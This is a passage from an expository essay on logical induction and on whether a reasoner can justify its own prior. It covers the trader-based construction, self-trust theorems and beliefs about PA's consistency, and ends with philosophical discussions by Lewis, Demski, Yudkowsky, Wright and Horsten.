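For example, a trader that buys 0.8 − p shares at price p, and sells when this number is negative, turns every price into 0.8, where it stops trading. If a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 0.8 and sell one otherwise, the new price would jump from 1 to 0 at 0.8, and there would be no fixed point. The continuity requirement excludes such traders.

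The learner finds approximate fixed points by brute force. It goes through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever is true. The trader's total gains therefore stay below $1.

To defend against every efficient trader, the learner combines them into one. A program can list them all by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit. For the k-th trader and each whole number b, the learner makes a copy that limits its trades so that it can never lose more than b dollars. The combined trader adds up the trades of all the copies, with weight 2^(−k−b) for each, and the k-th trader joins on day k. Together the copies can lose at most

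the sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × b = 2 dollars.

If some trader exploited the market, a copy of it with a large enough budget would too. A fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains would eventually exceed the $2 that the other traders in the combination could lose, so the combined trader would also have unlimited gains. But the learner's prices keep the combined trader's gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

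### Learning faster than proof

The prices of a logical inductor converge, because otherwise a trader could forever keep buying a sentence at a low price and selling it at a high one. The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution over the consistent completions of T.

The learner also recognizes patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. If a program can efficiently list theorems A₁, A₂, A₃, …, then Pₙ(Aₙ) converges to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program g always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but T can prove this only one input at a time, by running g. The learner eventually gives "g(n) is 0, 1 or 2" a probability near 1 by day n, even if running g(n) will take billions of days. If the price were noticeably below $1 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share in one of these claims, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat.

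When no efficient method predicts the individual answers, the learner assigns probabilities that match how often each answer occurs. For a digit of π far enough out, it gives "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 0.1 until it can compute the digit.

### Knowing its own prices

A logical inductor needs no special symbol like Pr for its probabilities. It is a program, so "the price of A on day n is above 0.6" is an ordinary arithmetical sentence, which T can prove or disprove because running the program gives the price. The inductor can therefore learn about its own prices the same way it learns about the outputs of g.

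Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any efficiently computable list of sentences Aₙ, with a lower bound aₙ and an upper bound bₙ for each day. Let δₙ be a margin that shrinks to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

- If Pₙ(Aₙ) is between the bounds by more than δₙ, the learner gives "aₙ < Pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(Aₙ) is outside the bounds by more than δₙ, the learner gives that sentence a probability below εₙ.

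If the learner kept making larger errors, a trader could look up the price of Aₙ and bet on the mispriced sentence about it. The theorem gives no guarantee when the price is within δₙ of a bound. It also concerns lists of sentences, so on a given day the learner may not yet have worked out how a particular sentence relates to its own prices.

The learner's expectation of its own current expectation also becomes accurate, so in the long run the learner satisfies the averaging condition that Christiano proposed as a weaker alternative to the schema.

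### A price that settles near 0.8

For each day n, let Sₙ be a sentence for which T proves

Sₙ ↔ Pₙ(⌜Sₙ⌝) < 0.8.

Sₙ is true exactly when its own probability on day n is below 80%. If the price were 0.7 on infinitely many days, Sₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could buy shares for 70 cents that would eventually be worth $1. If the price were 0.9 on infinitely many days, Sₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could sell worthless shares for 90 cents. The same argument works for any fixed distance from 0.8, so Pₙ(Sₙ) converges to 0.8.

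Each Sₙ is still either true or false. The price on day n might be 0.79999997, which makes Sₙ true, or 0.80000002, which makes it false. Anyone who computes the price exactly can tell which, and on later days the learner's probability for Sₙ moves to 1 or 0.

The traders cannot profit from this difference on day n. Their orders must vary continuously with the price, so they cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.8. They also have no efficient way to predict whether the price will fall above or below 0.8. If a trader could pick out an endless series of days when the price was below 0.8 at least 90% of the time, it could pay about 80 cents on those days for shares worth at least 90 cents on average. As a result, the proportion of true sentences among S₁, …, Sₙ keeps returning to near 0.8, although it need not converge.

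The 2013 schema left a similar uncertainty, but about an infinitesimal difference. A logical inductor's price is an ordinary fraction, and its uncertainty comes from the limits on its traders' computing power and precision.

### Trusting its later prices

Let f(n) be a later day, chosen by a rule that is not too hard to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the learner's probability for Aₙ on day n approaches its day-n expectation of the probability it will give Aₙ on day f(n). In the long run, it expects to become neither more nor less confident of Aₙ. This is the averaged form of van Fraassen's Reflection principle, applied to a reasoner that may change its mind just by computing for longer.

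A conditional version is closer to what people usually mean by trust. Roughly, if the learner supposes that its later probability for A will be above 0.95, it gives A a probability of at least about 0.95 now, even if it otherwise thinks A unlikely.

The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a gradual threshold. Let s be 0 if the later probability is at most p, and 1 if it is at least p + δ, with a straight line in between. Let 1(A) be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Then, up to an error that shrinks to zero,

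Eₙ[1(A) × s] ≥ p × Eₙ[s],

where Eₙ is the learner's expectation on day n.

A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let A be the sentence "On day f(n), my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, A is false, so a logical inductor that supposes this correctly gives A a probability near 0. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives A a probability of about 0.5. It defers to its later belief except where the exact value of that belief would show it to be wrong.

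The theorem does not cover Christensen's example of the drug that makes people think they can fly, because it defines the later probabilities as the outputs of a fixed program. This definition leaves out drugs, memory lapses and cosmic rays. A physical machine running the program would still have to consider whether its later outputs would match those the program specifies.

### Confidence in consistency without a proof

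A logical inductor that studies PA comes to trust PA for proofs of any specified length. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The inductor's probability on day n that PA does not prove a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer converges to 1. If PA is consistent, each of these finite consistency statements is a theorem. A program can also write the statements down quickly, because it can use the definition of f without computing f(n). The result therefore follows in the same way as for the slow program g.

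The same applies to stronger theories, such as ZFC, the standard set theory. If ZFC is consistent, a learner that studies only PA comes to expect that no ZFC proof of f(n) or fewer symbols reaches a contradiction. A learner that trusted every theory until it saw a contradiction would have the same expectations. But if a program efficiently lists inconsistent theories, a logical inductor also learns to distrust the n-th one by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

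The full consistency statement Con(PA) covers all lengths at once, and PA, if sound, neither proves nor refutes it. The learner never becomes certain of such a sentence or its negation. If the sentence's price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share when the price was below 1/2, another when it was below 1/4, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in total. Since the sentence stays true in some plausible world, the possible value of these shares would have no upper limit, and the trader would exploit the market. A similar trader prevents the price from rising to 1.

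None of this conflicts with Gödel's second theorem. The learner does not prove Con(PA), and the probability it assigns to Con(PA) in the limit need not be high. Its trust consists of high probabilities for separate statements, each of which PA can prove. No theorem the prover lists can rule out a non-standard model of PA in which an infinite "number" codes a contradiction, so the learner continues to give that possibility some probability.

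The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a stronger condition, that a reasoner should approach certainty that every number has property P as it sees more and more examples, and eventually all of them. A logical inductor does not meet this condition, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can meet it.

Someone who doubts that PA is consistent should not find these results very reassuring. The theorems assume that the theory under study is consistent, so they only describe how a learner comes to trust a consistent theory.

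### The list of traders as a prior

Two logical inductors can receive the same theorems from the same theory and still assign different probabilities, because they list the traders in different orders. The order determines the weights 2^(−k−b), which act as a prior. A trader near the top of the list affects the probabilities early and strongly, while the millionth trader has no effect until day one million and then starts with almost no weight.

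The order eventually stops mattering for a sentence that T decides, since every logical inductor's price for it converges to 1 or 0. It can matter forever for an undecided sentence such as Con(PA). The theorems guarantee only that the limiting price is in the wide range from C × 2^(−κ) to 1 − C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is some positive constant. These bounds also depend on a choice of reference machine, as the Solomonoff prior does, because κ depends on the programming language and C has to compensate for the difference.

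The learner can represent this prior completely. The list, the weights and the rule for setting prices are parts of one program, and the learner can form beliefs about what that program does. It can also estimate how large its errors tend to be on a given kind of question, because "my price for A on day n was wrong by more than 0.2" is an arithmetical sentence whenever T decides A.

Revising the prior is harder. Experience changes the traders' influence but not their starting weights, much as Bayes' rule shifts probability between hypotheses without changing the weights they started with. A copy that has made money can take larger losses, and one that has used up its budget in some plausible world stops trading for good.

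The learner's beliefs about the list can also have some effect. Traders have access to all the prices, including those of sentences about other traders, so one could imitate whichever trader the learner currently expects to do well. The learner would then be acting on its opinion of its own prior. But the imitator must already be on the list, with a weight fixed in advance. If the learner concluded that someone had chosen the list's order carelessly, it could not replace that order.

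### No guarantee for any given day

The logical induction criterion restricts only the long run. If all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 were set to zero, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day, or even from a million. A learner can therefore satisfy every theorem about self-knowledge and still be entirely wrong about itself on any particular day.

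No computable function can give the date by which the learner's beliefs become reliable. Suppose one gave, for each sentence A and each error ε, a day after which the price of A would stay above 1 − ε if A were a theorem. We could then determine whether any sentence A is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of A and the other for an error ε and a day after the function's date for that ε on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price converges to something below 1, so only the second does. But no program can decide theoremhood for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, so there is no such function.

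The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It searches blindly through lists of prices, and it enforces the traders' budgets by checking every plausible way of labelling the sentences being traded as true or false. For 100 sentences there can be 2¹⁰⁰ of these labellings, or about 10³⁰. Users cannot direct it to a particular question either. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's method, which is also impractical but shares its basic idea with useful techniques for combining predictions. They leave open whether a simplified version with a small set of fast traders would work well in practice.

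In a shorter 2017 account of the work, Garrabrant acknowledges that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A price may rise because thousands of traders with good records are buying, even if none of them is buying for a reason that a person would recognize.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a "heuristic estimator" that would take a mathematical claim and a set of informal arguments, and return a best guess that further arguments could change. Suppose the task is to estimate how many numbers x up to N are such that x and x + 2 are both prime. A number chosen at random between 1 and N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so treating the two conditions as independent gives an estimate of N/(ln N)². A further argument is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime.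 Together, the known corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the first estimate is the same, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the correction removes every pair except 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, but they know of no estimator that has all six. If such an estimator existed, its estimates could be explained by the arguments behind them, whereas a logical inductor's estimates can be explained only by its traders' records.

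### Which norms a computable reasoner can meet

Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductor violates the laws of probability at every step, because it assigns probability zero to all but finitely many sentences, including infinitely many theorems. This is a fault only if bounded reasoners should be held to a standard that no program can meet.

Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that it does not. Lopez-Wild proposes studying Bayesian agents whose beliefs and updates are computable, while ignoring limits on time and memory. If no computable agent can satisfy a norm, real agents have no duty to satisfy it. Lopez-Wild intends this as a middle way between the positions of Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr defends theories of ideal reasoners, partly because theories of limited ones seem to need an arbitrary decision about which limits excuse a mistake. Poor memory, for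 example, usually counts as an excuse, but a tendency to misread statistics does not. Thorstad replies that the relevant limits are those of an agent's fixed cognitive architecture, and accepts that what is rational then varies from one agent to another. All real agents share the limit of computability, so it sets the same standard for all of them.

Countable additivity is the rule that, for an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians require this only for finitely many events. Lopez-Wild's main theorem is that if a countable list of basic events generates all the others, every computable probability measure is countably additive. A computable agent that satisfies the weaker rule therefore also satisfies the stronger one, and Lopez-Wild concludes that countable additivity is the right norm for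 bounded agents.

The theorem does not apply directly to logical inductors, because their daily prices are computable but do not form a probability measure. The prices form one only in the limit, where they are not computable. The principle behind the theorem has a larger effect, because no program can compute coherent probabilities for all the sentences of a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. By Lopez-Wild's standard, bounded reasoners therefore need not be coherent about all of arithmetic, and the laws of probability cannot determine whether their mathematical beliefs are reasonable. The logical induction criterion could replace those laws, and a program can meet it.

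But Carr's objection applies to this replacement. The criterion protects the learner against traders whose running time is at most a power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues say the construction would work equally well with a stricter limit, which would produce a learner that notices fewer patterns. The patterns a reasonable learner must notice therefore depend on the choice of time limit, which the theory does not justify. Lopez-Wild avoids that choice by ignoring time, but a standard that ignores time cannot require a reasoner to notice a pattern before proving each case.

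## Whether a system can justify the prior it runs on

A logical inductor cannot replace the list of traders it starts with. Suppose a more flexible reasoner could replace its prior, and did so whenever it expected another to be more accurate. Nearly every prior would survive this test, so surviving it counts for little in a prior's favour.

### Every prior recommends itself

Let a reasoner give rain a probability of p, and measure the inaccuracy of a forecast x by its squared error, which is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it doesn't. The reasoner's expected loss from reporting x is

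p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The expected loss is smallest when x = p. A reasoner with probability 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.46 from reporting 0.2, while a reasoner with probability 0.2 expects a loss of 0.16 from reporting 0.2 and 0.41 from reporting 0.7. Each expects a lower loss from reporting its own probability than from reporting any other fixed number.

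A scoring rule that always has this result is "strictly proper", a term that *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) explains. Not all rules are strictly proper. If the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, a reasoner with probability 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.3 by reporting 1, so it does better to exaggerate. Strictly proper rules reward honest forecasts, which is a good reason to use them, but the choice of rule then guarantees that a prior succeeds by its own estimate. *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* objects more broadly to proofs that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. A deductive proof needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion, so these proofs must already assume what they set out to show.

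Even a reasoner that expects patterns to reverse will favor its own prior. After ten sunrises in ten days, Laplace's rule gives another sunrise a probability of 11/12, while a reversed rule gives it 1/12. The reversed reasoner expects a squared error of about 0.08 on its next forecast, and about 0.77 if it switched to Laplace's rule. Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* imagines asking such beings why they keep using priors that never seem to work. They reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!", treating past failure as a reason to keep the prior.

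Bayes' rule allows a reasoner to treat each occurrence of an event as evidence against the next, and in some situations this is correct. In Yudkowsky's example, someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the proportion of red stays the same between draws, and every proportion was equally likely at the start, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour and the balls are drawn without replacement, the probability is 7/11, and each red ball makes another less likely. Someone certain that each sunrise depended on drawing a "yes" slip from a barrel with a limited number of them would likewise grow less confident every morning.

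### Lewis's immodest methods

The philosopher David Lewis studied self-recommendation in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a systematic way of turning evidence into degrees of belief. A person can use an inductive method to estimate the accuracy of every method, including itself, but the estimates depend on which method they use. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, since readers cannot use a ranking to choose a magazine until they have decided whose ranking to trust.

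Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He thinks stable trust requires immodesty, because anyone who trusts a method whose own estimates favor a rival should switch to that rival. But immodesty alone is no reason to trust a method. In an example from Stephen Barker, a fortune-teller checks whether crystal gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, and sees the answer "Yes".

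To find out how much the requirement excludes, Lewis applied it to a family of methods due to Rudolf Carnap. Suppose that things come in k kinds, and that sᵢ of the s things in a sample are of kind i. The probability that the next thing is of kind i is then

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

In effect, the method adds λ imaginary things to the sample, divided equally among the kinds. With two kinds and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule. A larger λ makes the method learn more slowly, and with λ = 0 its probabilities equal the frequencies in the sample.

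Lewis used Carnap's measure of accuracy, which averages squared errors over many possible samples, to prove that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given evidence, so the map from each λ to the λ it recommends has a single fixed point. For example, with ten things in all and no evidence yet, Lewis's equations imply that λ = 2 recommends 1.5, which recommends about 1.17, and so on down towards 0.

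The fixed point is 0 whenever the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing. Someone who used λ = 0 after seeing a single black raven would be certain that the next raven was black. Lewis found this absurd, but he preferred to give up Carnap's measure of accuracy rather than the requirement of immodesty.

Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error. As Lewis (1974) explains in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, Spielman's remedy is to ignore a method's accuracy in circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. With this change, all the methods in the family are immodest on any evidence, and Spielman concluded that the criterion was "of no value". This slightly overstates the case, because the criterion still excludes methods whose own estimates favor a different method, but it doesn't help us choose between λ =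 2 and λ = 200.

The usual test compares a reasoner's probabilities only with rivals that assign probabilities to the same propositions. A stricter test might drop this restriction, and *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (2023) considers principles that do.

### Using a system and endorsing it

Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes simple belief in a system, which is accepting its rules, from reflective belief, which is accepting the further claims that would justify those rules. For example, someone who judges everything by its consequences might find that people who cultivate virtues produce the best outcomes. This person would have a simple belief in consequentialism but a reflective belief in virtue ethics. Demski calls a reasoner reflectively consistent if the system it uses is also the one it endorses.

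A simple Bayesian has a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. A reflective Bayesian also believes something that would make this a good idea. Demski considers several candidates:

- No other prior is better than mine.
- I cannot gain information without observing something.
- One of my hypotheses is true, or at least better than the others.
- My probabilities are calibrated, so that events I consider 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

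Demski doubts all of them. The calculation about squared error covers only fixed forecasts, so it doesn't show that one's own prior is best. Suppose a reasoner with probability 0.7 for rain trusts an expert whose probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. If the reasoner adopts the expert's probability, whichever it is, its expected loss is 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, an average of 0.17. Its expected loss from keeping its own forecast is 0.21. A reasoner can therefore prefer someone else's probabilities to its own without knowing what they are.

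The expert can be a computation, such as a primality test. A reasoner that gives a large number a 0.7 probability of being prime should expect a reliable test to have no loss, and should adopt the test's result if it has the resources to run it. Demski calls this a non-Bayesian update, because the reasoner changes its probabilities by thinking, without a new observation. A reasoner would need unlimited computing power to be justified in believing that thinking never gives it information.

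The coin reasoner shows what can go wrong when every hypothesis is false. If the coin is fair, the reasoner switches forever between its two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one time in three and that it lands heads two times in three. Whenever it is nearly certain of one, its forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.278, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 1/2. Demski says it would do better to settle on an even split, or better still to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but neither change follows from Bayes' rule.

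Demski says that a simple Bayesian can recognize the danger of endless switching and therefore prefer such a change. This is true only if the reasoner has other beliefs to draw on. The coin reasoner's prior assigns probability 1 to the reasoner eventually settling on the correct hypothesis, so a reasoner with only that prior would attribute every switch to bad luck.

Calibration is not a safe assumption either. Someone who would correct any miscalibration they noticed may still be miscalibrated, because they may suspect that their probabilities are off without knowing in which direction. Calibration is also a weak standard. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, a forecaster who always gives a probability of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern entirely.

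In the discussion below Demski's essay, a commenter doubts whether even a logical inductor trusts *itself*. The inductor comes to believe that a certain program gives reliable results, and we know that it is running that program, but it trusts the program only as it would trust any other good predictor. Demski agrees that this is a real philosophical problem, but thinks research can proceed without solving it.

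### Examining a mind with that same mind

If every belief needs a justification, then whatever justifies the prior needs one too, and so on. Yudkowsky responds that every belief is open to examination, but that people can examine their standards only by using the standards they already have. To decide whether to trust Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories, they can ask how well it has worked and whether the universe seems like one where it would work. They can also ask whether to trust their own brains. Natural selection shaped human brains for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, which is a reason for doubt. But it would also have quickly eliminated animals that expected every pattern to reverse, so people have some reason to trust their brains as well.

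This argument uses past success to support reliance on past success. According to Hume's sceptical argument, such reasoning is worthless, and Lipton explains why in *Tracking Track Records*. Even if we had independent evidence that induction has worked so far, we would need another induction to conclude that it is reliable in general.

Yudkowsky replies that the alternative to using one's best judgement is using something worse. There is no neutral starting point, and no argument that would persuade a rock. He also denies that all circular justifications are alike. If a sheet of paper reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams," believing it is a bad way to learn about helium, because nothing connects the writing to any atom. A brain, however, evolved to deal with its surroundings, which could explain why it is often right.

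Some people believe the Bible because it says it is the word of God, but anything that casts doubt on the book also casts doubt on that claim. Yudkowsky points out that people who lose their faith are still religious when they notice that nobody answers their prayers.

This is a good description of how people correct their mistakes, but it gives the reversed reasoner no reason to change. If that reasoner studied its own history just as carefully, it would agree that natural selection has always eliminated creatures like itself, and would expect to survive for that reason. Yudkowsky considers the objection that most randomly generated minds would still be wrong after making their beliefs fit together, and answers that evolution, not chance, produced ours. Only someone who already learns from the past in the usual way can use that answer. He offers no general test for telling acceptable loops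 from circular reasoning and leaves the matter to common sense.

### Trust without evidence

The philosopher Crispin Wright accepts that some of our most basic beliefs have no independent evidence behind them. In his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), he calls a proposition a cornerstone of an area of thought if, without a warrant for it, nobody could rationally claim a warrant for any belief in that area. The cornerstone of induction is that nature is full of regularities. A sceptic points out that all evidence for this depends on induction, and concludes that we have no warrant for it. Wright replies that this does not follow if some warrants, which he calls entitlements, require no evidence.

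Wright takes one kind of entitlement from Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. A starving castaway has no evidence that a strange fruit is edible, but should eat it anyway, since refusing means certain death. Similarly, if nature is regular, induction is the best way to find the regularities, and if it is not, no other method will do better. Wright mentions two weaknesses in this argument: some other method might happen to succeed in an irregular world, and the argument does not settle whether to expect the next emerald to be green or grue.

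Another kind concerns particular inquiries. Someone who counts the books on a shelf and gets 26 takes for granted that their eyes and memory are working, and that no books appeared or vanished during the count. They could have their eyes tested, but they would then rely on their eyes to read the result. Wright proposes that a person is entitled to trust a presupposition P of an inquiry if:

1. they have no sufficient reason to believe that P is false; and
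2. any attempt to justify P would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

Trust in this sense involves more than acting as if P were true. Someone with no opinion about whether their eyes are working cannot rationally conclude that it is snowing just because they seem to see snow.

These conditions exclude some arbitrary methods. For example, a gambler who picks racehorses by rolling dice is not entitled to trust the dice, because ordinary observation, which is more secure, would soon show that they are unreliable.

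Wright avoids circularity by not arguing for P at all, which he admits is "damage limitation". But if beliefs about the world rest on mere trust, they may seem no better than trust themselves, a worry he compares to rising damp. He replies that a person whose eyes are working can still know that it is snowing, though they can no longer know that they know it.

Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, adds a distinction between having a warrant and claiming one. A child can have a warrant for believing that an animal at the zoo is a zebra without ever considering whether it is a disguised mule. But an adult who claims to have that warrant can't say they have no view on whether the animal is a disguised mule. A simple Bayesian is like the child, while a reflective Bayesian claims a warrant and so has to answer such questions.

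Philosophers dispute whether entitlement is the right sort of answer. In *Entitlement and rationality*, Jenkins (2007) examines several defences of the idea that entitlement makes acceptance rational in the sense relevant to knowledge, and finds that none succeeds. In *Entitlement, value and rationality*, Pedersen (2009) rejects defences based on dominant strategies and expected utility, but develops another.

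The reversed reasoner is a problem here too, because by its own standards its failures are no reason for doubt, and every check it could make would rely on the same prior. Unlike the gambler, who has a more secure method than dice, it has nothing more secure than its prior. Wright could insist that a "sufficient reason" must be sufficient by the correct standards. That would exclude the reversed prior, but a reasoner would need to know the correct standards before it could tell what it was entitled to trust. Wright himself worries that entitlement might extend to wood spirits and gods.

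### From accepting a theory to believing it consistent

Mathematicians who use Peano arithmetic (PA) rarely doubt that it is consistent, although PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The implicit commitment thesis explains their confidence by holding that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its reflection principles, which express its soundness. In Solomon Feferman's strong version, anyone who accepts a theory ought to accept these principles on the same fundamental grounds. Walter Dean objects that a person can reasonably accept a theory like PA and nothing more.

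Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, agrees with Dean but defends a weaker thesis. Someone who knows PA can come to know that it is consistent without justifying that belief. Horsten describes how this could happen in three steps:

1. The person notices that they are disposed to believe every axiom of PA and everything that follows from the axioms.
2. They realize that their commitment to PA would collapse if they ever derived a contradiction. They must now either accept PA less firmly or come to believe that it is consistent.
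3. With Gödel's coding, they translate "PA is consistent" into the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

The commenter on Demski's essay found that logical inductors lack something like the first step, which gives a person a belief about themselves when before they had only beliefs about numbers.

The person cannot justify the second step, because they have no argument that PA is consistent. Horsten holds that they are still entitled to believe it, but Wright would allow them only to trust it. (As Graham and Pedersen note in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, Wright and Tyler Burge each developed a notion of entitlement, and Horsten draws on both.) It would be irrational to be certain of every axiom while thinking that PA might be inconsistent, since axioms that lead to a contradiction cannot all be true. The person may instead lower their confidence in the axioms. Horsten knows mathematicians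 who take this cautious attitude to the set theory ZFC, although they have no idea where a contradiction might come from.

The process would be circular if it implicitly relied on a theory that implies Con(PA). Horsten checks the arguments in the first and third steps and finds that both work in extensions of PA that prove no new arithmetical sentences. The new belief therefore comes from the second step.

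This answers the charge of circularity, but the conclusion is justified only if the starting point is. Suppose people believe everything a guru teaches simply because they assume he is holy. They could notice that they rely on him and come to believe that he is reliable, but they would not be entitled to this belief. In Horsten's process, reflection can only extend the justification a person already has for believing the axioms, whether or not they know they have it.

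It can sometimes expose a bad theory, though. Someone who followed the same steps from PA + not Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency, would have to give something up.

Horsten does not extend the argument from consistency to soundness, because the claim that everything PA proves is true uses the concept of truth, which a person who knows only arithmetic may not have. Horsten instead describes a route, due to Cezary Cieśliński, that starts from the principle that whatever an accepted theory proves is believable. A person who concludes that a claim is believable may then accept the claim itself, unless they have an overriding reason not to.

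### From axioms to priors

A consistent theory such as PA cannot prove its own consistency, whereas a reasoner automatically endorses its own prior. The coin reasoner is already certain that its predictions will converge to the right ones. Horsten's second step gives a user of PA a new belief, but it would not give the coin reasoner one.

The step has more force for someone who uses a prior without fully believing it. When they realize they are assuming the coin is biased, they can give some probability to its being fair. Even 1% would rise to about 53% after 40 heads in 80 tosses. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero, so the initial 1% has to come from someone thinking of the missing hypothesis.

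As in the guru example, a prior that came from an unreliable source gains no justification when its owner reflects on it. Hanson's pre-rationality condition is one attempt to specify what origins a prior would need to be justified.

Reichenbach's argument defends induction in general, but a prior is one particular way of doing induction, so the argument does not extend to priors. No prior is at least as good as every other in all circumstances. The probabilities a prior gives to all sequences of a certain length add up to 1, so if two priors disagree about those sequences, each gives some sequence a higher probability than the other does. The reversed rule even does better than Laplace's on 1, 0, 1, 0, …, where it gives the first four digits probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, compared with 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5 under Laplace's rule. Wright's two conditions for trust do apply to priors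 and explain why a reasoner may start from one without evidence for it, but they permit too many priors.

Yudkowsky's account applies directly to priors, but it needs a reasoner that has more than a prior and Bayes' rule. A reasoner with only those would always approve of itself when it examined itself. People can also run a calculation, compare their forecasts with the results, or think of a new hypothesis, and any of these can count against the prior they started from. Logical inductors have a limited version of this ability, because traders that bet badly lose influence. But a logical inductor treats everything the theorem prover lists as settled, so it can't examine the axioms this way.
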